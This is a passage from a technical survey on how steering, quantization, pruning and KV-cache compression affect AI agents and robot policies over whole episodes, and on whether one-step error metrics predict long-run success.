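*MemToC* (2026) used SAE features to steer models when a tool's answer conflicted with what they remembered. In episodes where a Gemma model had kept to its own answer, steering it towards the tool made it follow the tool 28% of the time, up from 3%. Strong steering away from the tool made models follow it 30 to 35 percentage points less often, but they then gave neither the tool's answer nor the one they remembered. A test that counted only rejections of the tool's answer would have scored this as a success.

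Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied an agent on live websites. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to choose from a list of available actions, but 32.6% of its actions weren't on the list. They trained a simple classifier to recognize these cases from the model's activations, then steered the model along the direction the classifier found. This corrected 85% of the invalid actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. When they changed only the format of the action list, steering corrected 58% of the invalid actions.

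These rates are for single actions, and Aghzal and colleagues don't report how often a steered agent completes a task. If steering reduced invalid actions from 32.6% to about 9.5% at every step, and errors were independent, the chance of taking ten actions without an invalid one would rise from 2% to 37%. But the steered agent would reach pages that the unsteered agent never saw, where the rates might differ. A valid action can also be the wrong one for the task.

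The researchers reran the agent on live websites, but they changed its prompt instead of its activations. They removed its original first action from the list of options and let it continue. At the next step, it chose the same page element as in the original run only 28% of the time. Some of this divergence might have happened without the edit, because live websites change. The comparison didn't include repeated runs with an unchanged prompt, so we don't know how much.

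Aghzal and colleagues also applied an SAE trained on ordinary text to the agent's activations. The features that best separated invalid from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words. The researchers only examined these features and never ran the agent on the SAE's reconstructions, so the experiment does not show how a language-model agent would behave if reconstructions replaced its activations.

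## What does compression do to language-model agents?

There is more evidence from whole episodes for compression than for any other internal edit, because people want to run compressed agents as well as study them. In most of these tests, storing a language model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 leaves the agent's success rate roughly unchanged. The success rate can stay about the same even when the agent makes far more mistakes along the way.

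### Twice the error rate, the same success rate

In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested quantized agents on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service requests. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent looks up and changes records by calling tools. They tested six models on telecom requests and four of those models on retail requests. For each of these ten combinations, they ran 456 episodes at each precision (114 tasks, four times each).

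At 4 bits, none of the ten success rates changed significantly. In the worst-affected combination, Gemma-4-31B on telecom requests, success fell from 66.7% to 65.4%, which is within the shift of about 1.5 points that repeating a run could cause. But the share of the agent's calls that named a tool outside its list rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The agent also made more calls per episode, so the number of these invalid calls rose from 649 to 1,646.

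Nearly all of the calls were to tools on the customer's side. In the telecom tasks, only the customer can run a speed test or switch off airplane mode on the phone, so the agent has to ask them to do it. The 4-bit agent tried to do these things itself about twice as often. Each time, the environment returned a "tool not found" message. The call changed nothing, so the agent could still ask the customer and finish the task.

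Errors rose significantly in only one other combination, Qwen-3.5-27B on telecom requests, where they went from 0.26% to 1.21% of calls. Quantization therefore did measurable damage in two of the ten combinations. At 8 bits, no combination had a significant rise in errors or fall in success.

### The limit on failed calls

τ²-bench ends an episode after ten failed tool calls. Jang and colleagues recalculated the success rate for stricter limits. If f_i is the number of failed calls in episode i, the success rate with at most K failures is

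$$S(K) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{episode } i \text{ succeeded and } f_i \le K\right]$$

For Gemma-4-31B on telecom requests, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit agents is 1.3 points when ten failures are allowed (K = 10), 7.5 at K = 5 and 16.7 at K = 2. Reducing the limit from ten to two lowers the 16-bit agent's score by about 10 points and the 4-bit agent's by about 25. In the other nine combinations, the gap widens by at most 0.2 points. Qwen-3.5-27B makes so few errors, even at 4 bits, that a limit of two hardly affects it.

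S(K) is calculated from episodes that have already finished. If the agent doesn't know about the limit, a real limit of two should stop the same episodes, so the calculation is probably accurate for this benchmark. It is less informative about work where a single mistake can be serious, because it counts a harmless call to a missing tool the same as a payment to the wrong account.

Among episodes with at least one failed call, the 4-bit and 16-bit agents each succeeded in 55%. Jang and colleagues take this to mean that quantization does not impair the ability to recover from errors. But the comparison slightly favors the 4-bit agent, because some of its errors came in episodes that would have had none at 16-bit, and those tasks were probably easier on average.

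Per-step results can therefore mislead in both directions. OpenVLA failed every task with nearly perfect reconstructions, whereas here the error rate per call doubled and success barely changed. The Tε bound allows the second result because it is only an upper limit on the loss. An agent with many per-step errors can still succeed in an environment that tolerates them, but may do badly in a stricter one.

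### More errors, but not always of the same kind

Quantization increased how often Gemma-4-31B made the mistakes it already made at 16-bit precision. Only 3 of the quantized agent's 1,646 invalid calls named a tool that the 16-bit agent had never wrongly called, and the frequencies of the wrong tool names correlated at 0.97 between the two precisions.

Jang and colleagues attribute this to decision margins. When two choices are nearly tied and rounding flips the result, the new choice is often a mistake the model sometimes makes anyway. They could not check this directly because they had no token probabilities. One result also shows that the error rate before compression only roughly predicts how much compression will increase errors. Gemma-4-26B-A4B made invalid calls at almost the same rate as its larger sibling (19.3%), but quantization increased the number of invalid calls by only about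 5%.

Some of the growth comes from repeating a single mistake. In one episode, the 4-bit agent called the same missing tool ten times in a row and hit the limit. The agent always chose its most likely token, and the error message evidently didn't change which token that was. OpenVLA stalled in a similar way.

A simple repair raised the 4-bit agent's success from 65.4% to 71.3%. Software checked each call, explained any errors and gave the model up to three more attempts, so only 82 invalid calls reached the environment. The repair brought no significant gain for the other four models tested.

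Compression can also change how a coding agent fails. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave four models competition problems and let them run their programs up to five times before submitting. They compressed the models with two standard 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, which choose the rounding using sample data. With AWQ, Devstral-Small-2507's failures shifted from crashes (53 to 37 per 115 problems) towards wrong answers (45 to 51) and other failures. The change in its failures was significant with both methods.

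Compression can also change how an agent succeeds. Over 345 attempts, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 27 problems at full precision and 25 with 4-bit AWQ compression. The full-precision model solved 17 of its 27 without running any code, while all 25 AWQ successes came after at least one test run. The compressed model may have become worse at writing a correct program straight away, or it may just test more often. Either way, the nearly equal totals are little evidence of how it would perform without a tool for running code.

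Mehboob and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of accuracy in any model, but the problems were so hard that this is weak evidence that compression preserves accuracy. With AWQ quantization, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's accuracy fell from 13.9% to 10.7%, meaning it solved almost a quarter fewer problems.

### Where agents collapse

*Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of quantization and pruning on 15 models, using a broader benchmark. Quantizing to 4 bits lowered scores for tool use and workflow planning by 1 to 3%, but it lowered accuracy on interactive tasks, such as text games and simulated science experiments, by 10 to 15%. You would expect this gap if errors build up over an episode, but the interactive tasks may just be harder. Each environment also had only 20 to 90 tasks.

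*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026) found that performance collapsed suddenly below 4 bits. Three models had to answer requests in Polish using weather tools with English names. The table shows the share of 67 tasks they completed at four of the six precisions tested.

| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 80.6% | 53.7% | 71.6% | 4.5% |
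| Bielik-Minitron-7B | 44.8% | 50.7% | 46.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama-PLLuM-8B | 19.4% | 22.4% | 22.4% | 1.5% |

All three models collapsed when precision fell from 3 bits to 2. Bielik-11B's dip at 4 bits could be chance, because its results there did not differ significantly from those at neighbouring precisions once Prejzner removed near-duplicate tasks and corrected for the number of comparisons.

The models failed in different ways, even the two Bielik models, although the smaller is a pruned and retrained version of the larger. At 2 bits, Bielik-11B made up an answer at the first step, without calling a tool, in 37 of its 64 failures. In 15 of those 37, it repeated a temperature from an example sentence in its instructions. The smaller Bielik usually continued for several steps before failing. Llama-PLLuM-8B mostly got values or the order of calls wrong, as it had at every other precision.

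These models are all Polish-focused, with 7 to 11 billion parameters and one family of file formats, so the threshold may be different for other agents. Scoring errors can also change where the threshold appears. An earlier version of the benchmark rejected correct answers if the model had rounded a number along the way, and the collapse then seemed to come between 4 and 3 bits.

### Compression errors that line up

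Two compressed models can predict text about equally well and still make different mistakes. Kennedy and Kennedy (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, compared low-rank truncation with pruning in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They put two written procedures in the prompt and asked the model for the steps of one. Each procedure had ten ordered steps, plus one that depended on whether the system was in maintenance mode. They counted a step as invented if it appeared in their collection of procedures but not in the one requested.

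| Model and compression | Perplexity relative to original | Extra invented steps per query (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, truncation | 1.069 | 1.73 (1.08 to 2.42) |
| Mistral-7B, pruning | 1.176 | −0.15 (−0.38 to 0.04) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mild truncation | 1.089 | 0.06 (0.00 to 0.17) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, stronger truncation | 1.290 | 1.29 (0.74 to 1.88) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pruning | 1.289 | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.13) |
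| Qwen3-8B, truncation | 1.17 | 0.21 (0.04 to 0.38) |
| Qwen3-8B, pruning | 1.17 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) |

According to Kennedy and Kennedy, a compressed model is usually accepted if its perplexity is at most 1.15 times the original's. The truncated Mistral-7B easily meets this standard but adds 1.7 invented steps per query.

The paper describes the two Mistral models as matched on perplexity, but the pruned model's perplexity was clearly higher. If anything, this strengthens the result, because the pruned model was worse at predicting text and still invented no extra steps. The paper also counts Qwen3-8B as acceptable at 1.17, which is above the paper's own limit. Mistral-7B is therefore the only clear case of a model that passes the perplexity check but fails this test.

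Their explanation is that the damage depends on the size of the error in the weights and on how much of it lines up. Let ΔW be the difference between the original weight matrix W and the compressed one. Its singular values σ_j measure how much of the error lies along each of its main directions, starting with the strongest. Two numbers then describe the error:

$$\text{coherent fraction} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{8}\sigma_j^2(\Delta W)}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F^2}, \qquad \text{error rate} = \frac{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F^2}{\lVert W\rVert_F^2}$$

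For a whole model, the sums run over all its weight matrices. Truncation removes entire directions, whereas pruning removes individual weights scattered across each matrix. One plausible reason for the difference is that scattered errors partly cancel. A hundred errors of size 1 add up to 100 if they all have the same sign, but typically to only about 10 if their signs are random.

A model fails this screen if its coherent fraction is above 0.7% and its error rate is above 1%. The rule sorted all six compressed versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B correctly, but the thresholds come from those same six, so they need testing on new models. The difference in coherent fraction is also small, at 0.8 to 0.9% for truncation and 0.5 to 0.6% for pruning. Quantization also caused some invented steps (0.10 per query, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.20) at an error rate similar to that of a failing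 truncation.

In this test, the model only lists steps and does not act in an environment. Some of the invented steps may come from the other procedure in the prompt, which would mean the model is mixing up two documents. A real agent that tried an invented step might get an error message and correct itself, or it might carry the step out.

### Quantized robot policies

For robot policies, the tests are closed-loop and much larger. *LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) ran four quantized policies for over 180,000 episodes. On the standard LIBERO tasks, 8-bit and 4-bit weights caused almost no loss in performance. The study then ran the original and quantized policies on the same tasks from LIBERO-plus, which varies conditions such as camera angle, lighting and instruction wording.

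Some losses appeared only on harder tasks. QuantVLA, a 4-bit method designed for robot policies, lowered GR00T N1.5's success rate by 0.2 percentage points on LIBERO and by 4.2 on LIBERO-plus. On the mildest changes in LIBERO-plus, the quantized policy did as well as the original, but on the hardest ones it succeeded 43.8% of the time, compared with 56.2% for the original. Easy tasks can evidently hide damage, as can a generous limit on failed calls.

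Plain rounding to 4 bits did at least as well as the specialised methods. It did not measurably reduce success on LIBERO-plus for three of the four policies. The fourth, UniVLA, chooses discrete actions one token at a time and lost 1.5 to 4.3 points, depending on the method. Errors on recorded frames would not have predicted these results. For π0.5, the average action error varied about twentyfold between methods with the same success rate.

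Which layers are compressed can matter more than the number of bits. In *VLAQuantBench*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) rounded nearly all of OpenVLA-OFT's weights to 4 bits and its activations to 8. Success fell from 100% to 21.5% on the Spatial suite and from 97.5% to 2.5% on Object. When they left only the final output layer at full precision, success was 97.5% on Spatial and 97.0% on Object. That layer has 28,672 of the model's more than 7 billion weights, but it directly produces the robot's movements. Bukhari and colleagues left OpenVLA-OFT's action-producing part unquantized, which may be why the model did so well in their tests.

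Researchers also can't test groups of layers separately and add up the losses, because quantizing more layers can improve performance. With 4-bit weights and activations, quantizing 126 layers of π0.5's action expert reduced the success rate to 7.0%, but quantizing another 41 raised it to 70.5%. On recorded observations, the larger edit also had the smaller action error in 217 of 219 chunks, so the improvement began within single predictions, before the robot's movements could affect anything. Adjusting the quantization with data from two episodes eliminated the collapse in success rate.

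Simulated results may be too optimistic. On a physical arm, Xu and colleagues found success rates of only 14 to 32% with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, although the same setting had not lowered π0.5's success rate in simulation. The comparison is indirect because the physical policies were trained separately. With 8-bit weights, the physical policies stayed within 6 points of their full-precision success rates.

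When weights are quantized to 2 bits, the choice of states in the recorded data matters. Suppose a layer computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is always near zero in that data. The quantizer can then round w₂ very coarsely with little effect on its score. If a small mistake takes the robot to a state where x₂ is large, the rounding error affects y and pushes the robot further off course. Chen, Chamadol and colleagues (2026) call this *quantization drift* in *Quantizing in the Loop*.

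Researchers ran a 2-bit policy 256 times. They then quantized the original policy again, using states from those runs and recorded images with altered lighting and cropping. On LIBERO-plus tasks, this raised GR00T N1.7's success rate from 55.9% to 57.5%, compared with 61.8% at full precision. The altered images may account for some of this small gain. A short round of fine-tuning brought the success rate to 60.4%. On a physical arm, a 2-bit policy succeeded in 58 of 75 trials and the original in 59.

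### Compressing the agent's cache

A language model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every earlier token so it doesn't have to recompute them. This *KV cache* grows with each web page or tool result the agent reads. To save memory, developers can delete entries or store them in fewer bits.

Deleting cache entries is risky because nobody knows which ones the agent will need later. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Online KV Cache Compaction for LLM Agents*, deleted 80% of the cache from each completed turn of a search agent based on Qwen3.5-4B. In the table, the first two methods delete entries as soon as a turn ends. One keeps the entries the model uses when it repeats the turn, and the other keeps those it uses at the token that closes the turn. The third deletes entries one turn later, based on which ones the agent has used in the meantime.

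| Method | Correct answers (typical turns) | Score for collecting facts (typical turns) |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 46.0% (20) | 44.6 (24) |
| Immediate, repeated turn | 32.8% (51) | 24.6 (82) |
| Immediate, closing token | 45.3% (40) | 24.3 (50) |
| One turn later | 44.0% (38) | 37.3 (39) |

Waiting recovered most of the lost performance, but the agent still needed many more turns than with a full cache. Liu and colleagues also tried adjusting the remaining entries to match the original attention outputs more closely, but this did not help much. With a one-turn wait, it gave 39.8% correct answers, compared with 44.0% for plain deletion.

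Longer runs can cancel out the computation that compression saves. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports two compression methods that shrank the cache on AppWorld tasks but raised the total attention work to about 6 and 60 times that of the uncompressed agent. A test on a fixed transcript could not reveal this increase, because the transcript's length never changes.

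The effect of compression also depends on how much the agent can look up again. *AgentKV* (2026) found only small or uncertain differences between cache-deletion methods on airline tasks, where the tools' responses repeat much of the current state. *SideQuest* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) instead trained a model to choose what to delete, which cut peak token use by up to 65% with little loss of accuracy.

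Some multi-turn tests are not closed-loop. The test in *TRACE* (2026) replays the correct earlier calls before each turn, which is teacher forcing with whole turns instead of tokens. In that test, a model with a 4-bit cache succeeded on 47.2% of turns, and one with 2-bit storage for tool results succeeded on 46.9%.

### Which compression is safe?

The evidence is strongest for 8-bit weights. For most other methods, it depends on the model, the layers and how much the environment forgives.

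| Compression | Main evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | No significant loss for customer-service agents, and at most 6 points on a physical robot arm | Safe in the tests so far |
| 4-bit weights | Success often unchanged, but more errors in some agents and losses of 10 to 15% on one set of interactive tasks | Often safe if mistakes are cheap |
| 3-bit weights | Moderate changes in the Polish agents, but large losses on a physical robot arm | Needs testing for each model |
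| 2-bit weights | Collapse in all three Polish agents; two robot policies stayed within 2 points after special quantization and fine-tuning | Unsafe with ordinary methods |
| 8-bit activations | Anything from no loss to almost complete failure in robot policies | Depends on the layers |
| 4-bit activations | No successes in three of four robot policies with plain rounding of the whole policy | Unsafe without calibration |
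| Low-rank truncation | Invented steps in a listing test | Unproven for agents that act |
| Pruning | Few or no extra invented steps in the same test | Promising, but that test involves no actions |
| Deleting 80% of the cache | Accuracy often close to the original if deletion waits a turn, but longer runs | Usable if accuracy and total work both hold up |

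## Does better one-step accuracy predict better long-run performance?

A one-step score can be good enough to rank several edits even if it can't show that an edited agent will perform well over a long task. For example, a researcher who has ten compressed versions of an agent but only has time to fully test two would want to know whether the two with the lowest one-step error are likely to be the best.

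Researchers usually check this with a rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same candidates. It is 1 if the orderings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A useful measure of error should have a correlation with success close to −1, because candidates with lower error should succeed more often.

Most of the evidence comes from separately trained models, not from edited copies of one model. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) found that two self-driving models with identical prediction error on recorded drives can differ dramatically in how well they drive. Prediction error correlated much better with driving performance when the recorded data and the error measure were chosen carefully.

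### Objective mismatch

Some agents plan with a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The agent uses the model to simulate many sequences of actions, picks the one with the best predicted result, carries out the first part and plans again. Developers usually train the model to predict single recorded steps, hoping that good plans will follow. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, used the term *objective mismatch* for the gap between the goals of predicting single steps and planning well.

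One study compared prediction accuracy with reward for 1,000 world models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. On recordings of expert runs, more accurate models tended to earn more reward. On data covering the whole range of possible states, accuracy had no clear relationship with reward.

Another of their experiments resembles an internal edit. They changed only the last layer of one cart-and-pole model, about 1% of its parameters, searching for changes that lowered the reward without making the predictions worse. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's score for predicting recorded steps rose slightly. This shows that such changes are possible but not that they are typical, because a deliberate search finds harmful changes that an ordinary edit would rarely hit.

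Lambert and colleagues also tried weighting states near the best path more heavily in training. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best path in advance. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the many other remedies proposed since.

### Better predictions without better plans

In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) looked for the same mismatch in a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a kind of world model that predicts an internal representation of the next observation instead of its pixels. Each model has its own scale for these representations, so raw prediction errors can't be compared between models.

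Their solution was a *frozen decoder*. They trained a small network D to read the physical state s, such as a block's position, from the model's representations of real observations, and then stopped training it. If z is the representation of the real next observation and ẑ is the model's prediction of it, the decoder gives two errors:

$$E_{\text{repr}} = d\big(D(z_{t+1}),\, s_{t+1}\big), \qquad E_{\text{pred}} = d\big(D(\hat z_{t+1}),\, s_{t+1}\big)$$

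Here d is the squared error relative to the variance of the state. E_pred is the one-step error, and E_pred − E_repr is the part of it that the prediction adds. This difference is zero when the prediction is perfect, even if the decoder is poor.

Cheung and He then trained an existing model for five more epochs (passes through the training data) and tested its planning after each one. The task was to push a block to a goal position. The table shows averages over three training runs.

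| Extra epochs | Change in one-step error | Planning success | Success where training data were sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | −32.0% | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| 2 | −36.8% | 93.6% | 85.8% |
| 3 | −37.9% | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| 4 | −39.3% | 94.7% | 88.3% |
| 5 | −39.7% | 94.7% | 87.5% |

The first epoch improved both prediction and planning. Over the fifteen checkpoints from epochs 1 to 5, the correlation between prediction error and planning success was −0.010. Including the original model changes the correlation to −0.88, almost entirely because of the improvement in the first epoch. Nikolić and colleagues found a similar pattern in quantized language models, where KL divergence tracked benchmark results over the full range but not among the versions closest to the original.

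Success was already at 90%, which may have left little room for improvement, so Cheung and He looked separately at starting positions with few examples in the training data. Success there began at 80% and still didn't improve after the first epoch.

That deals with the objection fairly well, but the experiment is too small to rule out a modest link between one-step error and success. In the first epoch, success rose 4.4 points as error fell 32%. At the same rate, the remaining drop in error would have raised success by about 1.1 points, and Cheung and He estimate that a single evaluation can't resolve differences smaller than 4 to 7 points. With only fifteen checkpoints, a measured correlation near zero is also compatible with a true correlation between about −0.5 and 0.5. One-step error didn't help in choosing among these late checkpoints, but it may still have had a small effect on planning.

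A second task gives stronger evidence. When an agent had to get through a doorway between two rooms, extra training cut the one-step error by 93%, yet planning success changed by −0.7 points (95% interval −4.2 to 3.1). The original model succeeded 82 to 88% of the time, so there was room to improve. But its one-step error was only about 1% of the variance in position, and may already have been too small to make plans fail.

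Planning results also varied a lot by chance. In a third task, moving a cube, the success rate of one unchanged model ranged from 58% to 84% depending on the evaluation's random seed. Two identical models, each evaluated once, could therefore have differed by 26 points.

### Low loss and bad output

The ranking of models that write token by token can reverse between teacher forcing and free generation. Zhou, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining*, report a side experiment with a model that watches video of a game and writes out the player's keyboard and mouse events. It must also regularly record which keys and buttons the player is holding down. They trained three versions that handled timing information differently and ran them on a five-minute recording.

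| Version | Teacher-forced loss | Complete records of held keys and buttons | Mouse events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 99.5% | 3,427 |
| Real times | 0.249 | 0% | 1,735 |
| Times marked as unknown | 0.265 | 0% | 0 |
| Timestamp digits masked in the input | 0.770 | 53.7% | 43 |

The version with the lowest loss never produced a complete record, while the one with three times the loss did so more than half the time. Masking the timestamp digits probably makes later digits harder to predict, which would raise the loss without damaging the records. The version with unknown times produced no mouse events at all, so the lowest-loss version wasn't the worst in every respect. A single recording is weak evidence of how often such reversals happen.

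Even when one-step accuracy ranks agents correctly, the size of an improvement can mislead. *LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on simple games where the best moves could be calculated. In some settings, over 60% of an agent's moves were optimal, but it almost never finished the game. The gap between move accuracy and completion was especially large in a list-editing game where the agent can't undo a wrong deletion. If every mistake is fatal and mistakes are independent, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% leaves success over 100 steps at practically zero, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% takes success from 37% to 90%.

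Scoring the states that an agent visits by itself doesn't always fix the problem. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *TurnOPD*, studied agents during on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher on the student's own episodes. They measured the KL divergence between the two models at each turn t and compared failed episodes with successful ones:

$$G_t = K_t^{\text{fail}} - K_t^{\text{succ}}$$

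If KL showed where the student was going wrong, G_t would be positive. In a task requiring several linked searches, G_t was positive, but mainly in the early turns. In ALFWorld's household tasks, it was mostly negative and fell further as episodes went on, so the student diverged from its teacher more when it was succeeding.

Their explanation is that failing agents tend to repeat themselves, and any competent model can predict the next word of a repeated text. Suppose both models assign the same share λ of their probability to continuing the repetition. The KL divergence between them is then at most 1 − λ times the divergence between the rest of their distributions. With λ = 0.9, a divergence of 1 nat in the rest adds at most 0.1 nats to the total. The KL figures alone can't confirm this explanation, but if it is right, an edited agent that keeps repeating a failed command could look very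 faithful to the reference agent.

### Open-loop and closed-loop driving

An open-loop driving test compares the path a model plans with the path a human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car and other traffic reacts to it.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for driving models tested both open-loop and closed-loop. Among seven models, distance from the human path had a rank correlation of only −0.36 with the closed-loop score. The model with the smallest distance had the second-lowest closed-loop score. Seven models are too few to rule out a fairly strong link, but distance was not a reliable guide to closed-loop performance in this sample.

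An open-loop score designed around safety did much better. The NAVSIM benchmark checks whether the planned path would cause a collision or leave the road, and gives credit for progress along the route. Among eight models its score had a correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score (higher is better on both). Multiplying just three of its parts did equally well:

$$\text{score} = \text{no collision} \times \text{on the road} \times \text{progress}$$

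Some rankings still reversed. SafeDrive, a very cautious model, came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving, where going too slowly lowers the score. NAVSIM also replays recorded traffic, so other drivers don't react to a car that hesitates, and it never gets stuck behind them. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats scores like NAVSIM's as proxy evidence and recommends at least one closed-loop test alongside them.

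Better one-step accuracy can strongly predict better long-run performance within one family of models. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports that closed-loop failures, like open-loop loss, fell as a power law as training compute grew. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), open-loop error followed a power law as training data grew, but closed-loop driving did not keep improving.

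### Robot arms

Results for robot arms also depend on what differs between the candidates. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared 27 policies in simulation. The squared error of a policy's actions had a rank correlation of −0.61 with its success. This error ranked policies perfectly when only the length of training varied, but in nearly reverse order (+0.90) when the amount of training data varied.

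Huang and colleagues then counted errors only in critical moments, such as a grasp, and processed the predicted actions much as the robot would before executing them. The overall correlation improved to −0.87, and the correlation when the amount of data varied improved to −0.70. Most of the gain came from counting only critical moments, which supports the earlier point that averages can hide the steps that decide a task.

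In *RACE*, Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) disturbed one policy in two ways that changed its mean squared error by nearly the same amount, about 2.5%. Small disturbances throughout the task lowered its success rate by 4 points, while larger ones at critical moments, such as lining up a lid with a box, lowered it by 40.

Their own score also takes account of when an error occurs. Each recorded step t gets a value p_t, which is 1 if the policy's error is no larger than the normal variation between successful runs and lower otherwise. The score for a run of T steps is the average of the running product:

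$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\,\prod_{u=1}^{t} p_u$$

Suppose a run has 100 steps, and every step scores 1 except one, which scores 0.1. The ordinary average is 0.99 wherever that step falls. Averaging the running product of the scores gives 0.18 if it is step 10 and 0.90 if it is step 90, because an early mistake makes the rest of the recording less relevant.

In simulation, this score had an average correlation of 0.83 with success, compared with 0.52 for validation loss and −0.22 for squared error (with signs changed so that 1 is ideal). Part of the advantage comes from tuning the method for each task. Over a wider set of tests, the score's average correlation was 0.80 with this tuning and 0.69 with the same settings for every task.

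Changing how one-step errors are weighted cannot reveal a failure that never occurs in the recordings. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) tested several kinds of policy in 930 runs on a real arm that had to pick up a ball. Among policies trained on 200 demonstrations, lower error correlated with lower success (+0.90). The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs, and in 96% of its runs the arm never left its resting position. The recordings contain no such failure, because the person giving the demonstration always moved the arm eventually. However, they begin with still frames, where doing nothing is correct. When Cowling removed those frames from the training data, success rose from 2 in 40 runs to 34 in 70.

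Two of the policies, SmolVLA and π0.5, had almost the same error, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of all runs and π0.5 in 73%. In runs where the arm moved, their success rates were almost the same (71% and 73%). Among those SmolVLA runs, error predicted success well (correlation −0.81).

Some of the reversal between policies may come from the scoring, because Cowling measured errors over 24 to 100 future steps depending on the policy. Within each kind of policy, lower error went with higher success, but the number of demonstrations predicted success about as well as the error did. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, error did not predict which would do best.

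### When a one-step score is useful

One-step scores predict long-run performance best when the candidates differ a lot, and in only one respect. For internal edits, the closest equivalent is applying one method at several strengths, such as quantizing a model to 8, 4 and 2 bits. Comparing a pruned model with a quantized one is more like comparing two kinds of robot policy, where the one with the better one-step score can perform worse in the long run.

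One-step scores are good at catching gross failures. Cowling recommends checking action error on held-out demonstrations to detect broken training runs and to decide when to stop training. The choice of score matters even for these uses. For policies that generate actions from noise, validation loss rose two- to fivefold during training while action error stayed level or fell. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have ended all of those runs a tenth of the way through.

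One-step scores can also narrow down a list of candidates if the researcher keeps several. In the simulations by Kim and colleagues, their score ranked the best of twelve checkpoints first in only 44% of training runs, but in the top five in 95%. For ordinary validation loss, the figures were 31% and 75%. Running full tests on only five checkpoints would cut the work by more than half and, with Kim and colleagues' score, would rarely miss the best one.

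This kind of screening should compare only candidates from the same family. In Cowling's experiment, a policy called ACT was the most successful of those trained from scratch, but it had the highest error of all the policies, so a screen across all of them would have discarded it first.

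## Can an edited component be trained to hold up over whole episodes?

If every version of an edited agent fails in closed-loop runs, a researcher can try to repair one instead of looking for a better candidate. SAEs and transcoders are small networks, so more training may help if it covers the states where the edited agent goes wrong. Imitation learning has a standard method for finding those states.

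### DAgger

Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It has four steps:

1. Record an expert doing the task, and train a learner to copy the expert's actions.
2. Run the learner and save the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the existing data, retrain the learner on all of it, and return to step 2.

After N rounds, the researcher keeps the version that does best on validation. The expert can choose some actions in early rounds so a poor learner still reaches useful states.

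In one test, a simple controller learned from a human player to steer a kart around a track floating in space. With ordinary imitation, extra laps of data didn't help, because the player's laps were much alike and showed little about recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, ordinary imitation often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and so never showed how to get free. DAgger's learner also got stuck at first, but the expert then supplied the right move for those situations.

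DAgger's guarantee uses recoverability, u, the largest cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over afterwards. Let ε_N be the lowest average error that any single policy of the learner's type could achieve on the states from all N rounds. If N is roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the trained versions satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

If one correct action returns the line-following robot to the line, lowering its error rate on the floor to 1% through retraining would cut its loss from 10.9 steps out of 50 to about 0.5.

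The guarantee assumes unlimited runs in each round and a strongly convex training loss, which has a single best solution that training can reliably find. Neural networks' training losses aren't strongly convex. The bound also depends on what the learner can represent. If no SAE with 64 active features can reproduce the reference agent's actions on both ordinary and unusual states, ε_N stays high however many rounds the researcher runs.

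DAgger suits internal edits unusually well because the reference agent is always available as the expert. It can label any state in one pass through the network, and it provides its activations and a probability for every action. If the goal is fidelity, its labels are correct by definition, even in states where it would go on to fail the task. Most of the work is in running the edited agent through new episodes in every round.

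### Decision trees that copy a neural network

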